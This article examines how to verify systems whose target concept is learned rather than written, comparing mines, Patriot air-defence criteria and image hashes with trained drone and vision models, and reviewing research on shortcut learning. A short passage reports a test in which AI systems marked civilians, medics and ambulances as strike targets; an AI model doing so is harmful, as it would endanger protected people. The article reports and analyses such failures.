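# Verifying systems whose target concept is learned from data instead of physically specified

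## Two ways of telling a machine what to look for

Verification means showing that a machine meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. Many machines must react to one kind of thing and ignore everything else, as a mine must react only to vehicles and a spam filter only to spam. Their designers can define the target in two ways. They can write a rule in terms of what a sensor measures, or they can label examples and train a model until its outputs agree with the labels. The usual verification methods start from a written rule. It is harder to say how much they establish without one, and this problem arises wherever trained models make the selection, from weapons to chatbots.

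An anti-vehicle mine and a camera-guided drone can both be used to stop enemy vehicles. The mine's only rule is to explode when something presses on its pressure plate with more than 150 kg. The drone carries a small computer that runs a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the network labelled pictures of vehicles and adjust the weights until it produces the right labels, without ever writing down what a vehicle looks like.

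The 150 kg figure comes from *Target Profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. The paper also gives 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine and marks both figures as indicative only. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) put the anti-vehicle figure much lower, at perhaps 30 or 50 kg or more. Real mines vary, but the point here depends only on there being a figure that anyone can read.

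*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes ZIR, a Ukrainian camera-guidance kit for strike drones. The kit consists of a camera and computer, is about the size of a bar of soap, and can lock on to a target from a kilometre away. Its makers trained its recognition model on openly available data. The model's categories include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks.

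### Two overlapping sets

The *target concept* is the category that people want a system to respond to. For both weapons, it is enemy military vehicles. A *hand-specified signature* is an explicit, readable rule over measured quantities that stands in for the target concept, such as "more than 150 kg on the plate". A *learned concept* is the set of inputs that a trained model accepts, which is determined by the model's weights rather than a written rule. It need not resemble any idea a person has. For the drone, it is every camera image that would make the network output "tank", whatever the image shows.

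In weapons policy, a *target profile* is the set of sensor conditions, hand-specified or learned, under which a weapon applies force. Moyes treats the profile as an approximation of what the designers intended, and draws the relation as two overlapping circles, one for the things people intend to attack and one for the things that match the profile.

An enemy truck that sets off the mine lies in the overlap. A loaded school bus that sets it off is a *false positive*, something the system accepts that is outside the target concept. An enemy motorcycle too light to trigger the plate is a *false negative*, something in the target concept that the system doesn't accept. The *proxy gap* is everything in the two circles outside the overlap, meaning all the false positives and false negatives. If *T* is the set of intended targets and *A* is the set of things the system accepts, the gap is (*A*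 \ *T*) ∪ (*T* \ *A*), where the backslash means "without". Both the truck and the bus press the plate, so nothing inside the mine distinguishes them. The bus counts as an error only because people did not intend it as a target.

Even fairly sophisticated hand-specified signatures have this gap. Missile-defence systems typically identify targets by radar signature, sometimes combined with speed and direction. Minor and colleagues note that such systems have fired on civilian aircraft that matched the profile, though they say this was unusual because operators normally keep the systems under tight control.

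Learned concepts have the gap too. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports a test in which the US company Vals AI had 14 AI systems mark targets in an AI-generated image. One version of the prompt described a realistic scene with wounded people and medics, and another presented the image as a computer game. Leading systems marked civilians, medical staff and ambulances as targets. The test shows that such false positives can happen, but because the scene was artificial, we can't use it to estimate how often they would happen in the field.

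This does not make the written rule safer. Weight is a crude measure, and a camera picks up far more about a vehicle than a pressure plate does. ZIR's model has separate categories for civilian cars and tanks, so its proxy gap may well be smaller than the mine's. Article 36 also points out that crude profiles risk hitting the wrong things, while very narrow ones risk missing real targets whose sensor data do not match closely enough. The written rule's advantage is that people can work out where its gap lies. They can learn whether a school bus falls inside the mine's profile by looking up what a school bus weighs, but no such calculation exists for the drone.

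How much harm a gap does depends on what the system encounters. The *distribution* is the inputs a system receives in training, testing or use, and how often each occurs. Moyes gives the example of a commander who wants to hit armoured vehicles and uses a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. Suppose the weapon fires once, and every vehicle in the area is equally likely to trigger it. With 8 armoured vehicles and 2 civilian cars present, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is 8 in 10. If the distribution changes to 8 armoured vehicles and 32 civilian cars, the same rule gives a chance of 8 in 40, or one in five.

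For a trained model, the distribution also matters because the training examples help shape the learned concept. Two networks with the same list of labels can accept different images if one was trained on pictures from social media and the other on combat footage. This is part of why combat footage is valuable. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence firms train models on these frames, on condition that the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system.

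### Verification and validation

*Verification* compares a device with its rule. If a mine is meant to fire under more than 150 kg, a tester can press its plate with 140 kg and then with 160 kg, and see whether it fires only the second time. *Validation* means showing that the rule, or the system as a whole, serves its intended purpose. For the mine, it means asking whether "more than 150 kg" picks out enemy vehicles on a particular road in a particular month, given the farmers there at the time.

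A mine can pass either check and fail the other. For example, a perfectly made fuze still fires under a bus, and a mine with a well-chosen threshold is useless if its spring sticks.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, lists factors in a weapon's performance that divide the same way, though it does not use these two words. One is whether the weapon's target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, which is a matter for validation. The others are the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the trigger and the accuracy of the strike, which an engineer can verify against stated tolerances. The ICRC also warns that the legal definitions "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula", so validation involves human judgement even for the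 simplest mine.

People can still validate the drone by asking whether the things its network accepts are enemy vehicles. Verifying it is harder, because verification needs a specification to compare the drone with. "Respond to enemy vehicles" only restates the purpose, and no instrument measures whether an image shows an enemy vehicle, so a person has to look at it and judge. The drone would satisfy "respond to whatever the network accepts" no matter what it attacked. For the mine, engineers have a written rule that they can compare with both the purpose and the device. No one wrote such a rule for the drone, so it is unclear what engineers should verify it against.

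A trained network is also a written rule, in the sense that it is a long formula whose output for a given image can be computed by anyone who has the weights. This makes mathematical proofs about networks possible. But people need a specification to tell which things in the world fall inside it, and a file of several million numbers doesn't help them do that. Article 36 argued in 2019 that when machine learning produces a weapon's target profile, a person may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and the objects that trigger it wrongly may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

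Another approach is to specify how well the system must perform without specifying the rule it uses. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Шподарева, 2026) reports on a Ukrainian defence ministry trial of drones with automatic guidance. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven manufacturers passed. InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale test of the technology with a single scenario and set criteria.

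These criteria are a real specification that a drone can fail, but they specify only an outcome in one scenario and don't define what counts as a target. As reported, they count only hits, so they test for false negatives but not false positives. A drone that locked on to tractors just as readily would not have scored lower. The ministry says that a person decides whether to use the weapon, so it may be relying on the pilot to catch false positives.

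### Beyond weapons, and between the two ends

The same difficulty arises in software unrelated to weapons. Developers train a *reward model* on human preferences, typically by showing people pairs of answers and recording which one they prefer. They then use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. The target concept is something like "good answer", and the learned concept is whatever the reward model scores highly.

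A *content classifier* sorts posts, images or messages into categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful", so that a platform can remove or demote some of them. Developers usually train it on examples that human reviewers have labelled.

| System | Target concept | What the system accepts | A false positive | A false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Enemy vehicles | Anything over 150 kg on the plate | A school bus | A light motorcycle |
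| Camera-guided drone | Enemy vehicles | Images the network labels as a target | A civilian truck labelled as military | A tank under unfamiliar camouflage |
| Reward model | Good answers | Answers with a high score | A confident, wrong answer | A correct answer in an awkward style |
| Content classifier | Hateful posts | Posts above a score threshold | A victim quoting an insult | An insult in new slang |

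Ways of specifying a target fall on a scale, with physical specification at one end and trained networks at the other. The pressure plate is at the physical end, with a single quantity and a single threshold. Heat shapes and acoustic or radar signatures involve more measurements, but people can still state the conditions. Explicit software rules are slightly further along. A platform that deletes every post containing a word on a list is using a hand-specified signature, and so is a developer who rewards a program for passing a fixed set of tests. Template matching, which compares sensor data with stored examples of a target, is closer to trained networks, because a person can look at the templates but will find it harder to predict everything that might count as similar enough.

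Many systems combine components from different parts of the scale. Moyes discusses a weapon that would attack an object with a vehicle's heat shape unless it also detected a medical emblem. This rule is easy to read, but part of it is learned if a trained network detects the emblem.

A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 appears to have involved a mixture of this kind. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which retells *New York Times* reporting, reports that Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a chosen place, and that stored images of the terrain could keep it on course. Near the end of the flight, a model trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks would pick the exact point of impact. If the attackers wanted to hit a tank and the drone hit one, the strike lies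 in the overlap of Moyes's two circles despite the deaths, because the circles cover only what the weapon selects, not the people near it.

The drone's computer was unencrypted, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of target the developers had trained it to attack. A list of target types is evidence of what the developers wanted, but it doesn't show which images the network would have accepted as a propane tank.

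## Hand-specified signatures and how they are checked

Designers arrive at a hand-specified signature through a series of choices that other people can check separately. They start from an intent, such as stopping enemy vehicles. They look for a measurable quantity that tends to distinguish the targets, and set a threshold on it. Then they choose a sensor and a mechanism that turns the sensor's reading into a decision. Article 36 calls the automated part of this chain the "sensor-analysis-force process", in which a machine collects data, analyses it and applies force without a person assessing the data.

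### Mines

A pressure mine measures the force on its plate. The plate is the sensor, and the analysis may be done by just a spring. The mine explodes when a load compresses the spring far enough.

Most of the proxy gap arises when the designers replace "enemy vehicle" with "force on a plate", and no choice of threshold can remove that part of the gap. The threshold does determine which lighter things set off the mine. At 10 kg, the indicative figure for an anti-personnel mine, soldiers set it off, but so do most children, many animals and almost anything on wheels. At 150 kg, most people standing on the plate would not set it off.

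Both rules concern weight, so anyone can compare them without testing a mine. Anything over the anti-vehicle mine's 150 kg threshold is also over the anti-personnel mine's 10 kg threshold and would set off both. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines and leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. Article 36 recounts that negotiators argued over this kind of comparison, worried that sensitive fuzes and anti-handling devices might bring an anti-vehicle mine's target profile too close to that of an anti-personnel mine.

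### Sound and heat

Some torpedoes and naval mines use a ship's noise as their target signature. A ship's engines and propellers concentrate their noise at certain frequencies, which a navy can record. Suppose designers use an underwater microphone as the sensor and write the rule "noise between 100 and 300 hertz, above a set loudness, for at least ten seconds". The ten-second condition excludes a distant explosion but not a ferry with similar engines. The designers can discover this problem by checking a recording of the ferry against the rule.

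They could also narrow the rule to the sound of one particular warship, which Article 36 gives as an example of a profile that few unintended objects would match. A narrower rule produces more false negatives, since the same ship may sound different at another speed or after a repair. An enemy can also tow a noise-maker designed to match the rule.

Sensor-fuzed munitions combine several measurements. A shell or bomb releases small munitions above a group of vehicles, and each one turns as it descends so that its sensors sweep the ground. A simplified rule might be "warmer than the surroundings, and about the size of a vehicle". This rule rejects a campfire because it is too small and a shed because it is too cold. It accepts a civilian lorry with a warm engine, and may reject a tank that has stood cold all night. Adding another condition with "and" can only shrink the set of things the weapon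 accepts, so designers know that it can only reduce false positives and may increase false negatives.

This is harder to reason about than a weight, but anyone who knows a lorry's temperature and dimensions can still do it.

### Matching known images

Platforms that look for known illegal images, chiefly images of child sexual abuse, also use a signature. It is a *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the picture is slightly altered. Comparing files directly would miss altered copies, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes the file completely. Microsoft developed a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. Facebook published the code of another, PDQ, in 2019, so anyone can follow its steps.

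PDQ first reduces a picture to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values. It then uses a standard mathematical transform to describe the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps the strengths of 256 coarse patterns and converts them to a string of 256 bits, writing a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The program compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their fingerprints differ. Facebook recommends treating 31 differences or fewer as a match. If *L* is the list of fingerprints of known illegal images, *h*(*x*) is the fingerprint of a new picture *x*, and *d* counts the differences, the platform treats *x* as a match when *d*(*h*(*x*), *l*) ≤ 31 for at least one *l* in *L*.

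If every bit were an independent coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 31 would then be very strict, at about 12 standard deviations below the average, but real pictures are less random than that. A nearly blank picture has too little pattern to give a reliable fingerprint, so PDQ also produces a quality score, which platforms can use to discard such pictures.

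When a user disputes a match, a reviewer can find the entry that caused it, look at both pictures and recount the bits that differ. Each entry comes from a picture that a person judged illegal. The rule covers only copies, so it will miss a newly made image of abuse until someone adds that image to the list. Its matches are also harder to predict than those of a weight threshold. Anyone can say in advance that buses are heavier than 150 kg, but nobody can list all the innocent pictures within 31 bits of an entry, and reviewers can only test the pictures they have.

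### What people can do with a readable rule

Engineers can trace a hand-specified signature by writing each condition next to the requirement it serves and looking for conditions or requirements left unmatched. In the heat-and-size rule above, the size condition serves the requirement to ignore fires. If the requirements also include sparing civilian lorries, the engineers will find no condition that serves that one. They then know before any test that the weapon doesn't meet the requirement by itself, and that someone must meet it another way, for instance by limiting where commanders may use the weapon.

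Testers can also test at the boundary. If the specification allows the mine's 150 kg threshold to vary by 5 kg either way, a tester can load the plate with 144 kg and then with 156 kg. If the mine fires only under the heavier load, there is little reason to try 20 kg or 3 tonnes, because a spring that holds under 144 kg will hold under less, and one that gives way under 156 kg will give way under more. Two tests support a conclusion about every possible weight, but only because the tester knows how a spring behaves. When several conditions are joined by "and", the tester can keep all but one satisfied and move the remaining one across its limit. Four conditions then need eight tests, one on each side of each limit. The results apply to the fuzes tested, under the conditions of the test. Rust, frost and packed mud can shift a threshold, so a careful tester repeats the tests on old, cold and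 dirty fuzes.

The third use of a readable rule is to work out, without equipment, what would trigger the fuze. A full-size school bus weighs around ten tonnes, so each of its wheels puts far more than 150 kg on the plate. The same reasoning can reveal less obvious cases. A runner's foot typically strikes the ground with two to three times the runner's weight, so an 80 kg runner could exceed the 150 kg threshold for a fraction of a second. A tester who has done this calculation knows to check whether a particular fuze reacts that quickly.

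In Article 36's view, a commander doesn't need to know the sensor values in a target profile but does need to know what the profile will cover in practice. Commanders can know this only if testers have looked for unintended matches. For example, if a weapon responds to engine heat and testers tried it only on armoured vehicles, they would be wrong to tell a commander that it targets nothing else.

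### The Tornado shot down in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that a battery's computers calculate the altitude, speed and trajectory of whatever its radar tracks. The computers use the results to tell friendly planes from hostile ones and to distinguish types of missile, and they display each conclusion to the crew as an icon.

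People supply the criteria that the Patriot system uses to identify targets. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), operators set up the system by typing values into on-screen forms. They normally enter the values that all batteries share, including the identification criteria, at the battalion's command post, which then sends them to each battery. The software had changed by the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but the batteries still used explicit criteria that people had programmed.

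One set of criteria described anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so directly threaten a Patriot battery and its crew.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet up. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, apparently coming straight at them. They sent a signal asking the object to identify itself and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence.

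The inquiry found that the criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met the criteria as the aircraft started to descend. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq, and it listed them among the accident's contributing causes.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, gives a likely reason for the breadth of the criteria: armies place Patriot batteries all over the world, so the system has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics. If that is right, the criteria met a real need, and the fault lay in applying a worldwide requirement to one particular war.

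### The other causes

The second part of the rule was the missing reply. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment automatically answers a coded radio signal. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two versions, one encrypted (Mode 4) and one unencrypted (Mode 1). A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1 instead because its crew had not loaded the codes.

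"No reply" was thus also a proxy, standing in for "not one of ours", but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either.

The inquiry also found that the rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire, were too weak to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The crew followed these rules. They had trained to react fast and trust the system, using generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and with little focus on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that the incident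 had no single cause.

American investigators emphasised other causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles but identified three shortfalls behind its friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information with one another. Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never mounted. The board's unclassified summary does not discuss the breadth of the criteria, and the full report is secret.

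The board published figures that help explain why a broad rule was so dangerous in this war. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and hit two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft therefore accounted for two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, even though the batteries hit only about one for every 20,000 sorties.

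Unlike the Tornado incident, the F/A-18 shootdown began with an error in the sensor data, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Since the Tornado incident, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The missile found no ballistic missile, but its own radar detected the F/A-18.

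Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested to MIT Technology Review that interference between nearby batteries might explain the Tornado's loss as well. This is hard to rule out from public documents, but the RAF inquiry's account seems better supported. The inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses in both countries, and it concluded that the Tornado's real flight profile matched the criteria.

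Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, puts much of the blame on how the Army used automation. He thinks an automated weapon becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is inadequately trained, whatever the manual says about human control. The Army later began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

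Friendly fire of this kind has continued on other systems. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that its crew mistook for an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found faulty IFF equipment, unreliable data links and a crew that had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group. They held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire. The article mentions no fault in the ship's criteria for classifying targets, so better criteria might not have prevented the shootdown.

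### Finding the fault in the rule

The computer misclassified the Tornado using criteria that people had written, with no trained network involved. There was still a proxy gap, because a friendly aircraft on its way to land met the criteria. According to the inquiry, the computer applied them as programmed, so a tester who compared the software with its specification could have passed it that morning. The failure was one of validation, because the specification did not suit airspace full of coalition aircraft.

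But the investigators could say what was wrong with the criteria. They could see that the Tornado's descent met them, explain that this happened because the criteria were based on missiles from around the world, and propose fitting them to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Planners might have found the problem before the war. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, and whoever wrote those procedures had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. By comparing those speeds and heights and the battery's position with Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, someone could have worked out that an aircraft on a normal approach would look like such a missile if its IFF failed. The criteria are still not available outside the military, so outsiders cannot calculate how much tighter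 the criteria needed to be.

With narrower criteria, however, a battery might have failed to recognise a missile that was not on the list, had Iraq secretly bought one. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, concludes that armed forces should match the criteria as closely as possible to the known threat and keep revising them as intelligence changes. When the rule is explicit, engineers can check a revision for both false matches and missed missiles before adopting it. They can run the Tornado's recorded flight through the proposed criteria to see whether it would still match, then do the same with the flight profile of every missile they want the battery to catch.

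## How a concept is learned, and what looking inside the model can show

People described anti-radiation missiles to a Patriot battery by typing values into forms. To train a network to recognise military trucks, developers collect pictures of trucks, and people label each one "military" or "civilian". The network starts with random weights, so its first answers are guesses. It gives each picture a score, positive for "military" and negative for "civilian". A formula called the *loss* combines the scores and labels into one number, which is high when the scores don't match the labels. A program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step many thousands of times.

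After training, the network gives some possible pictures a positive score and others a negative one. The boundary between them is the edge of the learned concept. Nobody specified this boundary directly, and the training data shows only which side of it each training picture falls on. Developers accept this because they have no better way to specify what they want. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) points out that natural images are hard to describe with logic alone. A network can learn complicated patterns in them from examples.

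### How people's intent reaches the weights

Intent enters the data when developers decide which pictures to collect, when they write instructions for the labellers, and when each labeller decides what the instructions mean for a particular picture. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for reward models. Developers write guidelines about aims such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and paid labellers interpret those guidelines when they choose between two answers.

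A label records a verdict without the reason for it. One labeller may notice an army number plate and another a gun mount, but both write "military". A network trained on these labels can therefore learn to reach the same verdicts using features that neither labeller considered.

A classifier can also fail to learn parts of its guidelines. Suppose the guidelines for a content classifier state that a post in which a victim quotes an insult isn't hateful. If the training sample contains no such post, that exception has no effect on the weights. An auditor who read the guidelines might wrongly conclude that the classifier makes the exception.

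A model can learn the wrong concept even from correct labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a case from dermatology. Doctors had drawn in surgical ink around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely heavily on the ink. The ink helped predict the label because it reflected the doctors' judgement, but it would not help in a clinic where the network had to examine lesions before any doctor had marked them.

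Auditors can still learn something useful by reading the labelling instructions, relabelling a sample of pictures and measuring how often they agree with the original labellers. This resembles the way engineers trace each condition of a written rule to a requirement, but it checks only the data, not the concept the model learns from it.

### Two classifiers with the same perfect score

Suppose the developers have 1,000 training pictures, 500 of a military truck in a field and 500 of a civilian truck on a street. A classifier that uses the truck's shape and one that uses only the background would both label every picture correctly. Testing on new pictures from the same collection can't distinguish the two, because each type of truck appears with the same background there as well.

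Now suppose someone uses both classifiers in a region where the two kinds of truck are equally common and 70% of each kind stand in fields. The shape classifier still makes no errors. Given pictures of 500 trucks of each kind, the background classifier mislabels the 150 military trucks on streets and the 350 civilian trucks in fields. That is 500 errors in 1,000 pictures, the same rate as tossing a coin. If a share *p* of each kind stands in fields, the background classifier is right about *p* of the military trucks and 1 − *p* of the civilian ones, which averages to one half for any *p*.

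In a model with two weights, the training loss can be the same whether the model relies on shape or background. Let *s* be +1 for a military shape and −1 for a civilian one, and let *b* be +1 for a field and −1 for a street. The model's score is *w*ₛ*s* + *w*_b*b*. In the training pictures, *s* and *b* always equal the correct label (+1 or −1), so the logistic loss is log(1 + e^−(*w*ₛ + *w*_b)), which depends only on the sum of the weights. A model with weights of 4 for shape and 0 for background therefore has the same loss as one with 0 and 4.

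Each training step also adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. That difference, *w*ₛ − *w*_b, is the trained model's score for a military truck on a street. Whether the model classifies the truck as military or civilian therefore depends entirely on its random starting weights.

The model does worse if the background is the stronger signal, perhaps because it fills more of the picture. If *b* is +3 or −3 instead, each step changes the background weight three times as much as the shape weight. If both weights start at zero, the background weight ends up three times as large, and a military truck on a street scores *w*ₛ − 9*w*ₛ, which is negative. The model therefore classifies it as civilian, although classifying by shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

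D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained realistic systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records with small changes, such as a different *random seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights. The retrained models scored about the same on ordinary tests. They then ran *stress tests*, such as changing one feature of an input or comparing results between groups of patients, and in every application they found models with similar ordinary scores that behaved differently under stress.

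This fault differs from the one in the ink case, where the best possible score on the training distribution required using the ink, so any well-trained model would have shared the defect. In an underspecified process, a good model may exist with the same test score as the bad ones, but the developers have no assurance of getting it. People who have examined one trained network therefore know less about the next one than they might think, even if the developers used the same data and code.

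### Whether larger models still do it

When a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the target, researchers call this *shortcut learning*, a term Geirhos and colleagues discussed in 2020. Much of the early evidence came from small networks and deliberately skewed data, such as a 2019 collection of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water. Today's large models learn from large, varied datasets in which trucks appear against many kinds of background, so they might no longer have this problem.

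*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that scaling up has not solved shortcut learning. In its experiments, training on fewer examples per step reduced reliance on shortcuts. Developers usually choose that number for speed or convenience, so it is another incidental choice that can affect what a model learns.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, studied models that take both pictures and text. They started from 11,225 questions about pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors that a misleading feature could explain, such as concluding that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. For each candidate, they generated pictures with and without the feature, and they kept 124 for which at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse when the feature was present. The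 best of the 15 models they then tested answered 37.9% of the original questions correctly, slightly less than the 40.7% expected from random guessing.

That figure is weak evidence of how common shortcuts are, because the researchers picked questions that were hard in this way. The comparison between model sizes is more informative. On the generated pictures with misleading features, a Llama model with 11 billion weights scored 42.6% and one with 90 billion scored 38.1%. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, scored almost the same as each other. After extra training on generated examples, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on misleading features not included in that training rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. Yang and colleagues suspect that part of models' ordinary accuracy comes from shortcuts.

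Those models are all old now, but *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer ones with a design much like the truck example. The models judged statements about the real arrangement of coloured blocks pictured on a plain, such as whether one block could fit between two others. Each kind of statement has a simple cue in the flat picture, such as which object looks wider, and Dan arranged the scenes so that the cue gives the right answer exactly half the time. GPT-5.5 was right 96.0% of the time when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Across the three leading models tested, at low reasoning effort, this gap ranged from 18 to 37 percentage points.

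Some of this gap may have other causes, since pictures with a misleading cue can be harder. Two kinds of statement had this problem, and without them the gap was 7 to 29 points. But when Dan supplied the blocks' coordinates and defined the terms, the same models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly, so they could reason about the arrangement when they were given it. An ordinary test might have shown few errors, because in randomly arranged scenes four of the five cues agree with the truth for 82% to 99% of statements.

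Models can also take shortcuts that ignore visual evidence. *ASTERISM* (2026) studies questions that require several images. In three smaller open models, 75% to 85% of wrong answers matched an answer the model had given when it saw only one of the images, compared with about half expected if wrong answers were chosen at random.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six standard tests and found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It ranked first on held-out questions from the same set and beat radiologists by more than 10%. These results mainly show a flaw in the tests, whose wording gives away many of the answers. They don't prove that the models ignore images when they have them. But they do rule out asking a model for its reasons as an easy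 form of inspection, because the text-only model's explanations of X-rays it had never received were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

### Reading features from the activations

Someone who reads a mine's rule can predict, without a test, that the mine will go off under a bus. Inspecting a trained network would fully replace reading such a rule if it allowed the same kind of prediction. *Rule extraction*, a long-running line of research, aims to produce readable rules that describe a trained network's reasoning. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that without a principled way of matching the network's states to statements, any network can be read as containing any rule. An interpretation must therefore be possible to prove wrong.

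A *probe* tests the narrower claim that a network contains information about some feature of a picture, such as a field. As the network processes a picture, its neurons produce a long list of intermediate numbers called *activations*. Researchers record these for pictures with and without the feature. They then train a simple classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the activations, and measure its accuracy on new pictures. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the feature, though the network may not use it.

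In Dan's results, two open Qwen models contained information about where each block stood on the ground, but much of it did not reach their answers. A probe could recover the positions about as well as a program given exact measurements of the picture. When the same models had to draw a map of the scene, they compressed its depth to between a quarter and a third of what it should have been relative to its width.

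A *concept activation vector* comes closer to measuring whether the network uses a feature. It is the direction in the network's activations that leads from pictures without the feature towards pictures with it. Researchers calculate whether a small push in that direction would raise the network's score for "military", and usually report the share of military-truck pictures for which it would. The test succeeds if this share is clearly different from what random directions produce. If a push towards "field" raised the score for 95% of the pictures, and random directions produced nothing close to that, the developers would have good reason to suspect that the network relies on the background.

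But developers would first have to think of testing for fields. They would also need pictures of fields without military trucks, or of military trucks outside fields. The collection of 1,000 has neither, so a probe trained on it to find "field" might be finding the shape of the truck. Developers who have pictures of military trucks on streets can just run the network on them and count the errors. The vector may help to explain those errors, but it doesn't show where the boundary of the learned concept lies.

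### A readable rule on top of learned concepts

Developers can instead build a network so that part of it is readable from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, then a simple final step computes the answer from that list alone. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that predicts "pedestrian present" and "danger in front", and brakes because of the danger.

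Researchers measure how often the predicted concepts match human labels. They can also correct a wrong concept by hand and check whether the answer improves, which would show that the final step depends on that concept. People can read that step much as they can read the Patriot's criteria, but they can't read how the network detected a pedestrian, because most of these models predict the concepts with an ordinary opaque network. Debot and colleagues built a version that learns logical rules linking some concepts to others, though the rules still have to start from concepts that a network predicts directly from the picture.

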